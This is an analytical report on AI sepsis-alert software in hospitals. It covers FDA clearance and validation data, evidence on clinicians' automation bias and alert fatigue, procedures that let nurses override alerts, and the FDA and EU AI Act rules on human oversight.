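On 30 April 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared Bayesian Health to sell the sepsis component of its TREWS platform. The component's official name is the Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device. The FDA (2026) found it "substantially equivalent" to Sepsis ImmunoScore, an earlier product that scores patients once, after a doctor suspects sepsis. This type of clearance, known as 510(k), does not require proof that a device saves lives.

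The device is for adults from arrival in the emergency department or admission to hospital until the end of their acute stay, including time in an ICU. It displays "Sepsis Risk High", which clinicians must not use as their only basis for a diagnosis. The company has not validated it in children, maternity patients, patients within 90 minutes of surgery or trauma patients who are not yet stable.

The clinical evidence came from 7,732 encounters at four hospitals. Doctors reviewed the records of every patient who might have had sepsis and identified 233 cases.

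| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis flagged within 24 hours of onset | 79.4% | 74.2% to 84.6% |
| Patients without sepsis never flagged | 89.5% | 88.8% to 90.2% |
| Flags that were correct | 11.7% | 10.0% to 13.2% |

The company had set a target of more than 80% for the lower end of the interval on each of the first two measures. The device missed this target for patients with sepsis. The FDA cleared it on the "totality" of its performance, including the share of individual flags that were correct. A flag shortly after sepsis began could also count as correct, so the 79.4% does not measure how often the device warns early.

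The FDA's summary contains no mortality results and no separate figures for the ICU. Medical Device Network attributes the claim of 18% fewer deaths to the earlier TREWS study and correctly limits it to patients whose doctors responded promptly. It also says that this study secured the clearance, which the FDA's summary does not support. HealthDay (2026) went further and reported that the tool had "reduced deaths by nearly 20%" in dozens of hospitals, a claim it attributed to Johns Hopkins.

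Bayesian Health (2026) stated in its May announcement of the clearance that each hour of delayed treatment lowers survival by as much as 7.6%, many times the German ICU estimate. In September, the company announced that Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, had approved an add-on payment for the device. The payment gives hospitals a financial reason to use the device, but it adds no evidence about whether patients live longer.

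### Harm from treatment and lost attention

A false alert can harm a patient by leading to treatment she doesn't need. The MetroHealth trial found no sign of this. About 70% of patients in both groups received antibiotics, and fluid treatment and *C. difficile* diagnoses did not differ. But at SCREEN's rate of about 0.5%, a trial of 598 patients would have only about three *C. difficile* infections, far too few to detect a 30% increase.

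SCREEN was large enough to detect rare harms, and it found some. Among patients who triggered an alert, 80.8% received new antibiotics during their ward stay when staff could see the alert, compared with 72.2% when they could not. Intravenous fluids were given within 12 hours to 14.4% and 6.8%, respectively. If the adjusted results are correct, for every 1,000 patients, visible alerts prevented about 5 deaths but led about 7 more patients to start dialysis or similar treatment and caused one or two more *C. difficile* infections.

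The trial's estimates of harm and benefit depend on the same adjustment, so a hospital that accepts the lower mortality should take the harms equally seriously. Covid-19 can damage the kidneys, so the pandemic may explain some of the extra dialysis. The fall in multidrug-resistant organisms makes it harder to attribute all the harms to antibiotic overuse.

The harms could be different in an ICU. Many patients there are already on antibiotics, so a false alert is more likely to lead a doctor to add a broader drug or extend treatment. Extra fluid is more dangerous for a patient with failing lungs, heart or kidneys. An alert in the ICU is therefore a reason to examine the patient and look for infection, but a poor reason to give a standard volume of fluid automatically.

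Alerts also take staff away from other patients. In the FDA's validation data, 1,674 of 1,895 flags were false. If staff had spent five minutes checking each false flag, the checks would have taken about 140 hours, or about 38 minutes for every correct flag. In an ICU, those checks might delay a ventilator adjustment for another patient.

Most studies follow only patients with alerts or sepsis, so they cannot detect harm to other patients whom staff neglect while responding to an alert. SCREEN counted deaths among all eligible patients on its wards, so its mortality result includes any deaths from such neglect. The increase in resuscitation calls may be a sign of neglect, but it could also reflect sicker patients or staff who called for help more readily.

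## Why do clinicians over-rely on alerts?

Over-reliance can lead staff to act on a wrong alert, or to miss sepsis because no alert came. Both errors stem from automation bias, the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own search for evidence. The FDA's guidance for software makers, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), calls following incorrect advice an error of commission, and doing nothing because no prompt came an error of omission.

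### A wrong alert and a missing one

Suppose the 68-year-old woman from the earlier example is bleeding into her abdomen two days after bowel surgery. Her pulse is fast, her blood pressure is falling, and her score passes the threshold. The alert is reasonable, but the doctor treats it as a diagnosis of sepsis, orders antibiotics and fluids from the standard sepsis set, and moves on to the next patient. Nobody checks her haemoglobin for three hours.

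A man in his second week on a ventilator needs more and more of the drug that supports his blood pressure, and his skin has become mottled. The nurse wonders about a new infection but sees that his sepsis score is 22, well below the alert threshold of 35. The model is using blood results that are nine hours old. The low score reassures her, so she leaves the question for the morning round, and an infected catheter stays in place for another five hours.

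A hospital can find errors like the doctor's by reviewing patients who were treated for sepsis but turned out not to have it. Errors like the nurse's are harder to find, because the record does not show that a low score reassured anyone.

### How reliance develops

An alert can suggest sepsis before the clinician has considered it. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease care, quotes Skitka and colleagues' argument that automated cues make people less likely to look for other evidence or to use all the evidence they have. The risk is probably high in an ICU, where most patients have some abnormal result that fits sepsis, so a doctor who looks only for confirmation will usually find it.

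Clinicians also grow to trust software that appears reliable, because checking a tool that has been right many times seems like wasted effort. But a tool that has worked well for one group of patients may be less accurate for another. At Mass General Brigham, Epic's model was less accurate in the ICU than in the emergency department, so a doctor who learned to trust it in the emergency department could trust it too much in the ICU.

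Time pressure discourages clinicians from checking alerts. The FDA's guidance states that automation bias increases in urgent situations because the user cannot adequately consider other information. The review *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports the same concern about heavy workloads and adds that clinicians may reverse their own correct decisions.

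Fear of blame may also lead clinicians to follow alerts. Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues argue in the opinion article *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) that when an AI tool errs, responsibility spreads across the company that built it, the hospital that bought it and the clinician who acted on it. The clinician remains accountable whether she follows the tool or overrides it. If she expects more blame for ignoring a correct alert than for treating a false one, following the alert is safer for her, especially when a hospital protocol requires treatment.

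These explanations are plausible, but most experiments measure how far wrong advice misleads clinicians without showing which mechanism is responsible.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

The largest effect comes from a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on a standard scale of suspicion. Before each rating, they saw a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

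| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect, but even very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. According to the review, these figures should not be applied directly to practice, because the AI product was simulated. Sepsis alerts also differ because ICU staff may have just seen a run of false alerts, whereas the radiologists had seen ten correct suggestions in a row.

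*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), a much larger trial, found a smaller but still serious effect among 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Healthcare Dive reports that each participant read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive lung disease were. Some cases came with advice from a reasonably accurate model, and others with advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over.

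Clinicians working without AI were correct about 73% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased models lowered it by 11.3 points. On these figures, if a model performed like the biased ones for about one patient in five, the lost accuracy would cancel out the gain for the other four.

Two recent experiments point the same way:

- *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026) found that clinicians diagnosed autism correctly in 62.5% of cases when the software's suggestion was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. They felt somewhat more confident with the software on, but their confidence did not match its accuracy, so feeling sure is a poor safeguard.
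- *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) asked people to interpret X-ray images before and after AI feedback. Wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students. Correct feedback raised it by 13.4 points overall.

Such errors also affect real patients. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of computer-read heart tracings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm and clotting.

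All of these tools offered a diagnosis or a rating, whereas a sepsis alert mainly prompts someone to examine a patient. A doctor who does so after a false alert has made no error. At Johns Hopkins, clinicians agreed with only 38% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated, so they did not follow the software blindly. The experiments are most relevant to what follows an alert, when a doctor may accept a ready-made set of orders without reconsidering the diagnosis.

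### ICU doctors and unsafe doses

Two studies from Imperial College London tested ICU doctors on sepsis treatment rather than sepsis alerts. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 ICU doctors to each review 16 patients on a computer and choose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. For some patients, the doctors saw only the case. For others, they also saw either what colleagues had prescribed, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation with an explanation.

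Seeing the AI recommendation shifted doctors' fluid doses by an average of 90 mL an hour compared with the doses chosen by doctors who saw only the case. Seeing colleagues' doses shifted them by 70 mL an hour, which was not statistically significant. The results show that advice influences the doses experienced specialists choose. Neither their attitude to AI nor their years of experience strongly predicted how closely they followed the advice. The comparison does not prove that doctors trust software more than colleagues, because the two sources recommended different doses. It also does not show that the AI made treatment worse, because nobody knows the best dose for each patient.

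A later study, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), tested whether ICU doctors would catch plainly dangerous advice. The 38 doctors worked in a simulated unit with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis and chose doses. A screen then showed an AI recommendation, and the doctor could change the doses and say whether to stop the software if it were about to give the doses it recommended.

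Four of the six recommendations were safe. The other two were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaking heart valves and high blood pressure.

Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, so they would have let about 13 of 76 go ahead. The figure in the study's abstract is 92%, because it also counts doctors who asked for a senior opinion. In the abstract, this is compared with the 29% of safe recommendations that doctors stopped, but that figure leaves out requests for help, so the fair comparison is between 83% and 29%.

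This result is far better than the one in the mammography experiment. It is also better than the result of a dermatology study cited by Nagendran and colleagues, in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with wrong AI advice. The unsafe advice was easier to catch in the simulation because the doses were extreme, the doctors had already chosen their own, and they had no time pressure. The researchers had also told them that nobody had yet tested the software on patients in real time. A subtly wrong recommendation would be harder to spot at night on a full unit.

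Colleagues can reinforce a wrong recommendation as well as catch it. Each doctor had one unsafe case in which the nurse, following a script, tried three times to change the doctor's mind. Two junior doctors who had stopped the recommendation then allowed it. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion much more often than senior ones (70% against 28%), and in a unit where a senior doctor was available, that second opinion would probably have prevented many of their errors.

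### Did explanations reduce the error?

An explanation should help a clinician notice when the software's output is based on the wrong information. In Jabbour and colleagues' trial, half of the participants saw a heatmap showing which part of the chest X-ray had influenced the model. With the standard model, the heatmap raised the gain in accuracy from 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points. With the biased models, Healthcare Dive reports, the heatmap recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost, which was not statistically significant.

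The heatmaps sometimes highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, that to benefit, a clinician had to understand both what the heatmap showed and why the highlighted area was a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia.

Listing the factors behind the recommended dose did not increase the recommendation's influence on the 86 ICU doctors. The doctors' ratings of the explanations did not predict whether they followed the advice, so a hospital cannot tell whether an explanation will influence doctors by asking them if they like it.

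Eye-tracking data from 19 of the 38 doctors in the simulation suggest one reason explanations may not help. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues found that doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe. Nearly all the extra attention went to the recommendation. Each explanation drew 94 fixations in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, but the study was too small to establish whether that difference was real. Festor and colleagues add that doctors did not look back more at the monitor or the chart after unsafe advice, which may have been efficient because they had just examined both.

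The evidence on imaging is similar. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding an explanation raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

Explanations did not reliably reduce the harm from wrong advice in any of these studies. They might work better for sepsis alerts, because a nurse can check a statement like "Lactate rose from 1.8 to 3.9", while a coloured patch on an X-ray needs interpretation. None of these experiments tested such checkable explanations for a sepsis alert.

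### Can silence delay recognition?

The experiments above always showed participants a recommendation, so they tested errors of commission. They found that clinicians give weight to what software displays, which only indirectly supports the idea that a missing sepsis alert delays recognition.

The clinical trials do not fill this gap. The MetroHealth trial left out patients whom the model never flagged. SCREEN's mortality result includes any harm from false reassurance, but that harm cannot be separated from the alert's other effects.

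At Michigan, clinicians gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the septic patients whom version 1 of Epic's model missed, so the lack of an alert did not stop them from recognising most of these patients. But there is no comparison figure for care without the software, and the share might then have been the same, higher or lower.

A trial like SCREEN, in which wards switch from hidden to visible alerts, could follow septic patients who never trigger an alert to test whether its absence falsely reassures staff. While staff know that alerts are hidden, not seeing one cannot reassure them. If these patients waited longer for antibiotics after the switch, and other changes over time did not explain the delay, false reassurance would be the likely cause.

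A low score may give less false reassurance in an ICU, because it probably influences a nurse at the bedside less than it influences a ward doctor covering 60 beds.

### Why a unit can show both fatigue and over-reliance

*Fairness of artificial intelligence in healthcare* treats over-reliance and alert fatigue as separate biases, the first towards accepting the software's output and the second towards rejecting it. The same unit can easily have both, because staff learn different lessons from alerts and from the absence of alerts. The table applies this to the earlier figures for version 2 of Epic's model at Michigan, per 1,000 hospital encounters.

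| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 188 | 812 |
| With sepsis | 25 | 16 |
| How often the software is right | 13% | 98% |
| What staff may learn | Alerts are usually wrong | Silence is usually right |
| Likely error | Ignoring one of the 25 | Overlooking one of the 16 |

With experience, a nurse will come to discount the alerts and to assume that a patient without one does not have sepsis. That assumption is nearly always right, but mainly because sepsis is uncommon, so it is poor evidence that the system detects the cases that do occur.

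Different staff may also make different errors. A nurse who has seen hundreds of false alerts may close one without reading it, while a new doctor on the same shift may start the treatment bundle as soon as the next alert appears.

In the simulated ICU, the same group of doctors made both kinds of error, letting through about 13 of 76 unsafe recommendations and stopping about 44 of 152 safe ones. Some of those 44 decisions may have been reasonable, since the doctors' own initial doses varied widely. But telling these doctors to be more suspicious would probably have led them to stop more safe recommendations as well as more unsafe ones.

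Hospitals face this trade-off whenever they try to reduce alert fatigue. In the earlier hypothetical ICU, raising the threshold from 30 to 40 increased the share of correct alerts from 25% to 40%, which should make staff take alerts more seriously. But it also increased the share of unflagged patients who had sepsis, from 3.6% (25 of 700) to 4.7% (40 of 850). Staff might therefore trust the system more even though the absence of an alert had become a less reliable sign that a patient did not have sepsis.

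Warning staff that the software misses many cases may keep them watching for sepsis in unflagged patients, but it may also give them another reason to dismiss the next alert. It would be more precise to tell them that an alert is a reason to examine the patient, and that they should keep looking for sepsis in patients without one.

### Do clinicians lose skill?

Over-reliance differs from skill loss because a doctor who over-relies on an alert could still recognise sepsis with the software off, while one who has lost the skill would be slower or unable to.

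The reviews raise skill loss mainly as a concern. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* lists it as a risk of over-reliance, and Abdelqader and colleagues warn that junior clinicians' reasoning may slowly weaken when they hand mental work to software. Neither gives measurements of how well clinicians recognised sepsis before and after they began using alerts.

The mammography results do not show skill loss either. Inexperienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions more often, but the experiment measured how they responded to advice in a single test. To show skill loss, researchers would have to test the same clinicians without the software before and after months of use, or compare them with similar clinicians who never had it.

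Sepsis alerts may erode clinicians' skill less than software that does a whole task for them. At Michigan, clinicians ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria in 85% of sepsis cases, so they were still practising recognising sepsis themselves. Trainees are a greater worry because a nurse who has only worked with alerts may never learn to notice early sepsis unaided, and she would have no earlier performance to measure a decline against.

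### Training, uncertainty and judging first

Training is the most common proposal, but little direct evidence supports it. Alsolamy, Aldirawi and Che Hassan (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Education on Nursing Decision-Making in Intensive Care Units*, conclude that effective AI training reduces alarm fatigue and improves accuracy during events such as sepsis. Only three of the 34 publications they reviewed were original studies, and most of the others were reviews, which is too little evidence to support that conclusion so confidently.

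General lessons about AI may be less useful than practice with the local system's errors. A hospital could show staff ten real cases, including false alerts and patients whose sepsis the model missed, ask what they would do, and then reveal the outcome. Festor and colleagues suggest that a short briefing on the software's benefits and limits could have prevented the nurse from changing doctors' minds, but they did not test this.

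The software could also show its uncertainty. The ICU doctors in the 2023 study saw a single recommended dose with no range around it. Nagendran and colleagues suggest that the doctors might have followed the advice more closely if it had included an estimate of certainty. That would help when the software is right, but a high stated certainty could also make a wrong recommendation more persuasive.

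A sepsis alert may be more useful if it gives a frequency instead of a score. A doctor who reads "Of 100 patients flagged like this one, about 13 have sepsis" has reason to examine the patient and keep other diagnoses in mind. The software could also show when its latest blood results are old, which would have helped the nurse whose patient had a score of 22. The experiments described here did not compare displays with and without such information.

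A clinician could also record her own judgement before seeing the software's. She could then compare the two, which may make an error more obvious. Participants judged first in both the ICU simulation and the X-ray experiment. Doctors in the simulation stopped most unsafe doses, but wrong feedback still lowered accuracy in the X-ray experiment. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so they don't show how much the order helped. Committing to an opinion might also make clinicians more reluctant to accept good advice.

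Clinicians can't easily form their own judgment first when an alert appears unprompted. An ICU could instead have nurses record once a shift, before opening the sepsis score, whether they suspect a new infection in each patient. A 20-bed unit with 12-hour shifts would need 40 short entries a day. Unlike the other remedies, this would also prompt nurses to think about patients who have no alert.

A hospital could measure over-reliance by comparing clinicians' decisions before and after they see the AI result. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2026) proposes recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI result and the final decision, then counting changes from correct to incorrect and from incorrect to correct. In intensive care, the same record would show when a nurse suspected infection but dropped the concern after seeing a low score, and the patient later proved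 to have sepsis.

### How the FDA treats automation bias

Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, US law has excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. To be excluded, software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must use medical information such as patient data or guidelines, and it must support a professional's decisions with recommendations. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

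The FDA issued revised guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January. The agency uses automation bias to interpret the requirement for independent review, taking into account how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is. Software for critical, time-sensitive tasks fails the requirement because the professional is unlikely to have enough time to review its reasoning. The previous guidance, from 2022, placed time-critical decisions under the criterion on supporting recommendations.

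Sepsis alerts remain devices under the new version. In their March webinar slides, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) list software that detects a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and alerts a professional. They explain that this software gives a specific diagnostic output and supports a time-critical decision.

The revision did relax one rule. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements for software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. This could apply to a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from routine information. It does not apply to sepsis alerts or to programs that predict a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours, because those decisions are too urgent.

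*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a commentary from the law firm Cooley, objects that the FDA supports its account of automation bias with a single paper from 2004. The 29 January version still cites only that paper. The criticism is fair, but the later experiments described here strongly support the basic claim that wrong advice misleads clinicians. They offer much less support for the claim that urgency makes the problem worse, because none compared the same clinicians with and without time pressure.

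The FDA also assumes that clinicians who have time and a clear explanation of the software's reasoning will use them to review its advice. The doctors in the ICU simulation had both and still failed to stop about one in six unsafe recommendations. The label on Bayesian Health's sepsis device includes an instruction not to base a diagnosis on its flag alone, but following it takes time that clinicians are unlikely to have, according to the FDA's own guidance.

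## Can a clinician overrule an alert in practice?

Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure. A sepsis alert appeared in the record system. The charge nurse told him to take her to a room at once, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids. Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. This meant that her kidneys could not clear much fluid, and he feared that the extra fluid would collect in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, but he refused. A doctor who overheard them instead ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

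This account comes from Hart, who described the event a few years later in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026). A hospital spokesperson declined to comment on the case but said that the hospital uses AI to support its staff's judgement, not to replace it.

The article does not report whether the woman had sepsis, but the alert may well have been correct, since dialysis catheters are a common source of bloodstream infection. Hart objected to the fluids, not to the diagnosis. If staff can only accept or reject an alert as a whole, a nurse in his position has to choose between giving dangerous fluids and giving up the search for an infection.

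### From a score to an order

The software in Henderson sent a warning but did not order fluids. The hospital had decided in advance what should follow the warning. Hospitals make such decisions through standing protocols, which authorise or instruct nurses to take specified steps without waiting for a doctor. Each rule added to a protocol leaves nurses less to decide.

| Rule | Effect | What the nurse can still decide |
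|---|---|---|
| None | The alert is information. | Whether and how to respond |
| Duty to assess | She must check every flagged patient. | What to do after the check |
| Standing protocol | Tests or treatment start unless someone objects. | Whether this patient is an exception |
| Approval rule | A doctor must agree to any exception. | Whether to ask |
| Compliance audit | Managers count the steps that staff missed. | Whether an exception is worth defending later |

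Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that bedside staff had to assess every alert from a central monitoring team, which took them away from patients already known to be at high risk. He estimated that about half of these alerts, which were not limited to sepsis, were false. Kaiser replied that decisions remain with its care teams and that it rigorously tests and monitors its tools.

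Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* summarises an account that Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, gave to the *Wall Street Journal*. An alert flagged sepsis in a patient with leukaemia, and she was sure that the software had not taken the leukaemia into account. She said that hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol unless a doctor approved a departure from it, and that she could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the blood, although this cost the patient money and exposed him to infection, and the test was negative. UC Davis replied that its protocols are recommended, not required.

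Both statements could be true, since a recommendation works like a rule if nurses expect to be punished for not following it. But the negative test does not prove that the blood draw was a mistake. Patients with leukaemia are prone to severe infection and may show few signs of it, so a doctor might reasonably have ordered the same test. Beebe also represents the California Nurses Association at UC Davis, and the union has campaigned for laws on the subject.

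Audits add a less visible pressure to follow alerts. SEP-1, the federal quality measure, records whether each sampled patient with severe sepsis received every applicable part of the treatment bundle on time, and a case fails if any step is missed. Auditors select patients by their discharge diagnosis, not by whether software flagged them. A nurse can therefore lower the hospital's result by overriding a correct alert but not a false one, because a patient without a sepsis diagnosis never enters the measure. Unnecessary antibiotics for patients without sepsis do not count against the hospital, which gives managers a reason to make the protocol hard to refuse.

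None of the nurses quoted here mentioned SEP-1, so its influence on their hospitals is an inference from the incentives. The measure also leaves more room for judgement than staff may realise, because recent versions allow less fluid if a prescriber records a reason such as kidney failure.

### Why hospitals have protocols

Hospitals adopted these protocols because clinicians miss sepsis and treat it late. Among patients at Johns Hopkins who later needed a substantial course of antibiotics, clinicians rejected 29% of the alerts they promptly evaluated. At Duke, a nurse could wait an hour or two to reach a busy emergency doctor. A standing protocol lets the nurse take cultures and measure lactate in the meantime. It can also help a junior nurse whose concerns a senior colleague would otherwise dismiss.

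HCA Healthcare, a large American hospital company, sends sepsis alerts to staff's mobile devices. Staff then assess the patient and begin treatment if they confirm sepsis. According to Becker's Hospital Review, they screened patients an average of 12 minutes after the alert. This suggests that a firm duty to assess can produce a fast response. The company also reported that nearly 90% of more than 3,000 patients with severe sepsis or septic shock in California and Nevada survived in 2025. Without a comparison group, this survival figure is weak evidence of the protocol's effect.

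A protocol is easiest to justify for steps that do little harm if the alert is false, such as examining the patient. An ICU could therefore require assessment, allow nurses to start blood tests without an order, and leave fluids and drugs to a prescriber who has seen the patient. Even blood tests need an exception, as Beebe's patient shows.

### A workable override

An override should let a nurse stop a dangerous step quickly without leaving the patient untreated. Nobody has tested the procedure proposed below as a whole. Its time limits follow from the treatment guideline's one-hour and three-hour limits for starting antibiotics.

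Suppose an ICU patient on dialysis triggers an alert at 2 a.m. Her blood pressure is low, and the protocol calls for cultures, lactate, antibiotics and 2.1 litres of fluid.

1. The bedside nurse pauses the fluid. The pause takes effect at once and needs nobody's permission. She can pause any step that she would carry out herself, but only a prescriber can cancel it or rule out sepsis.
2. She selects a reason and adds a sentence: "Would harm this patient. On dialysis, oxygen requirement rising." Other reasons on the list might be a wrong measurement, a different cause for the abnormal results, treatment already under way, or the patient's own refusal.
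3. The system pages the ICU doctor, who must reach the bedside within 10 minutes because the patient may be in shock. If she were not in shock, the limit would be an hour. After half of that time without a reply, the page goes to a named deputy.
4. Everything else continues. The nurse takes the cultures, measures lactate, gives the antibiotics once a prescriber has ordered them, and checks the blood pressure every few minutes.
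5. The doctor examines the patient and confirms, changes or reverses the pause. If the nurse still believes that the step is dangerous, either of them can call a senior doctor.
6. The team reassesses the patient after an hour, or sooner if she deteriorates, even if everyone agreed with the override.
7. A review group later examines a sample of overrides, including ones that turned out well.

The first step matters most to nurses. Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts says he hears from nurses who cannot override software without permission from a supervisor "three floors away", according to MeriTalk. A pause removes that delay while leaving the final decision to a doctor. Nurses also need this power because many hospitals alert them first. In *Does AI-Driven Tool Improve Evidence-Based Care and Reduce Sepsis Mortality?*, the emergency doctor Wardi explains that the San Diego team chose to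 notify nurses instead of doctors.

Paging a doctor about every override would be unworkable. If an ICU has 20 alerts a day and 16 are false, doctors could get up to 16 extra pages a day, mostly to confirm that nothing is wrong. When a stable patient has no sign of a new infection and no treatment has started, the nurse's recorded reason and a timed recheck should be enough. A second clinician should be involved only when the patient may be in shock or there is a dispute about treatment. Nurses will occasionally rule out an infection wrongly under this approach, so the recheck has to catch those cases.

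Protection from reprisal has to cover some wrong overrides, because a nurse cannot know beforehand whether an override will be right. It need not cover careless ones. A fair standard is whether a competent colleague with the same information could have made the same decision. The same protection should apply to staff who follow an alert that proves false, or it will push them towards overriding alerts.

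U.S. Senator Markey's bill, the *Right to Override Act*, offers one model for the review. Each employer would need a committee that meets at least quarterly and has at least as many non-managers as managers. Staff could report outputs that they frequently have to override. Employers could not share override data that identify a clinician, except in legal proceedings or to inform patients about their care. Anonymity should make nurses more willing to record honest reasons for overriding, but it would make it harder for the committee to notice one doctor who rejects every alert.

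### One alert, one patient or the whole system

Staff can overrule software at three levels, and the higher ones need more authority because they affect alerts that nobody has yet seen.

| Action | Typical reason | Who should decide | When it should end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override one alert | The patient is bleeding, not infected. | The nurse or doctor at the bedside | At the timed reassessment |
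| Mute alerts for one patient | The team is already treating her pneumonia. | Her doctor, after telling the nurse | After a fixed period, or if her score rises sharply |
| Suspend the system | Laboratory results have stopped reaching the model. | A named senior clinician, available day and night | When someone has checked that it works again |

Some systems combine the first two actions. In San Diego, when a nurse answered that she suspected no infection, the system also silenced alerts about that patient for eight hours. A safer screen would have a separate option for muting the patient's alerts and show when they will resume. Suspending the system affects every patient on the unit, so staff must also switch to the fallback procedure.

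Individual overrides can help a hospital decide whether to keep using an alert system. UC Davis piloted BioButton, a chest sensor that tracked vital signs, on its bone marrow transplant unit. Beebe told Scientific American that the alerts were vague and that nurses noticed serious deterioration sooner. After about a year, the hospital decided not to adopt the sensor because its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitoring. Counting overrides and recording the reasons for them could reveal such a problem much earlier.

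### Are overrides usually right?

The share of overrides that prove right depends heavily on how often the alerts are wrong. At Michigan, 87% of the patients flagged by version 2 of Epic's model did not have sepsis. A nurse who rejected every alert unread would have been right 87% of the time, but would also have rejected every alert for a patient who did have sepsis.

In an ICU simulation at Imperial College London, doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. A third of the recommendations were unsafe, so about 63 of the 107 that doctors stopped, or 59%, were unsafe. If only one recommendation in ten had been unsafe and doctors had stopped the same shares of safe and unsafe ones, just 24% of their overrides would have been right, even though their judgement would have been no worse.

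The TREWS study suggests that clinicians reject sepsis alerts more accurately than chance would. About one in four flagged patients had sepsis, so random rejections would have been wrong about a quarter of the time. Clinicians' rejections were wrong about one time in eight, but they still rejected the alert for roughly 2,200 patients who met the criteria for sepsis.

Even this comparison may make overrides look better than they were, because a doctor who rejects an alert is less likely to order the cultures and antibiotics that many studies use to identify sepsis. To judge overrides properly, reviewers would need to read the record as it stood at the time, without knowing the outcome, and decide whether the doctor's reason was sound. None of the studies described here did this for sepsis alerts.

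If staff must answer seven questions to override an alert, they may follow a bad protocol instead or close the message without answering. But if an override takes one click on "not clinically indicated", the record will contain a reason that nobody thought about, and the override will be little different from dismissing the alert.

Hospitals can check their own records for signs that clinicians are overriding alerts without assessing the patient. One warning sign is a reason entered within seconds, before anyone has opened the patient's results or taken new vital signs. Another is a single reason that accounts for nearly every override. The clearest test is to compare how often sepsis occurs among overridden patients and among all flagged patients. If 25% of flagged patients have sepsis but only 12% of overridden ones do, clinicians are picking out patients who are less likely to have it.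 If both figures are 25%, their overrides are no better than chance, whatever reasons they record.

### What the EU AI Act requires

European law will require high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can override them. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider, usually the manufacturer, must enable the people who oversee a system to notice faults and interpret its output correctly. These overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse a particular output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. The provider must also help them remain aware of automation bias.

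Article 26 of the EU AI Act covers deployers, which for a sepsis alert means hospitals. According to Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The 2024 text of Article 26 also requires hospitals to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

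An override button would not have helped Hart, because the obstacle was a colleague's instruction, not the software. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, similarly argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. The Act's requirement that overseers have authority is more relevant to Hart's problem. But a hospital could assign oversight to a senior doctor, which might give the bedside nurse no new power to refuse.

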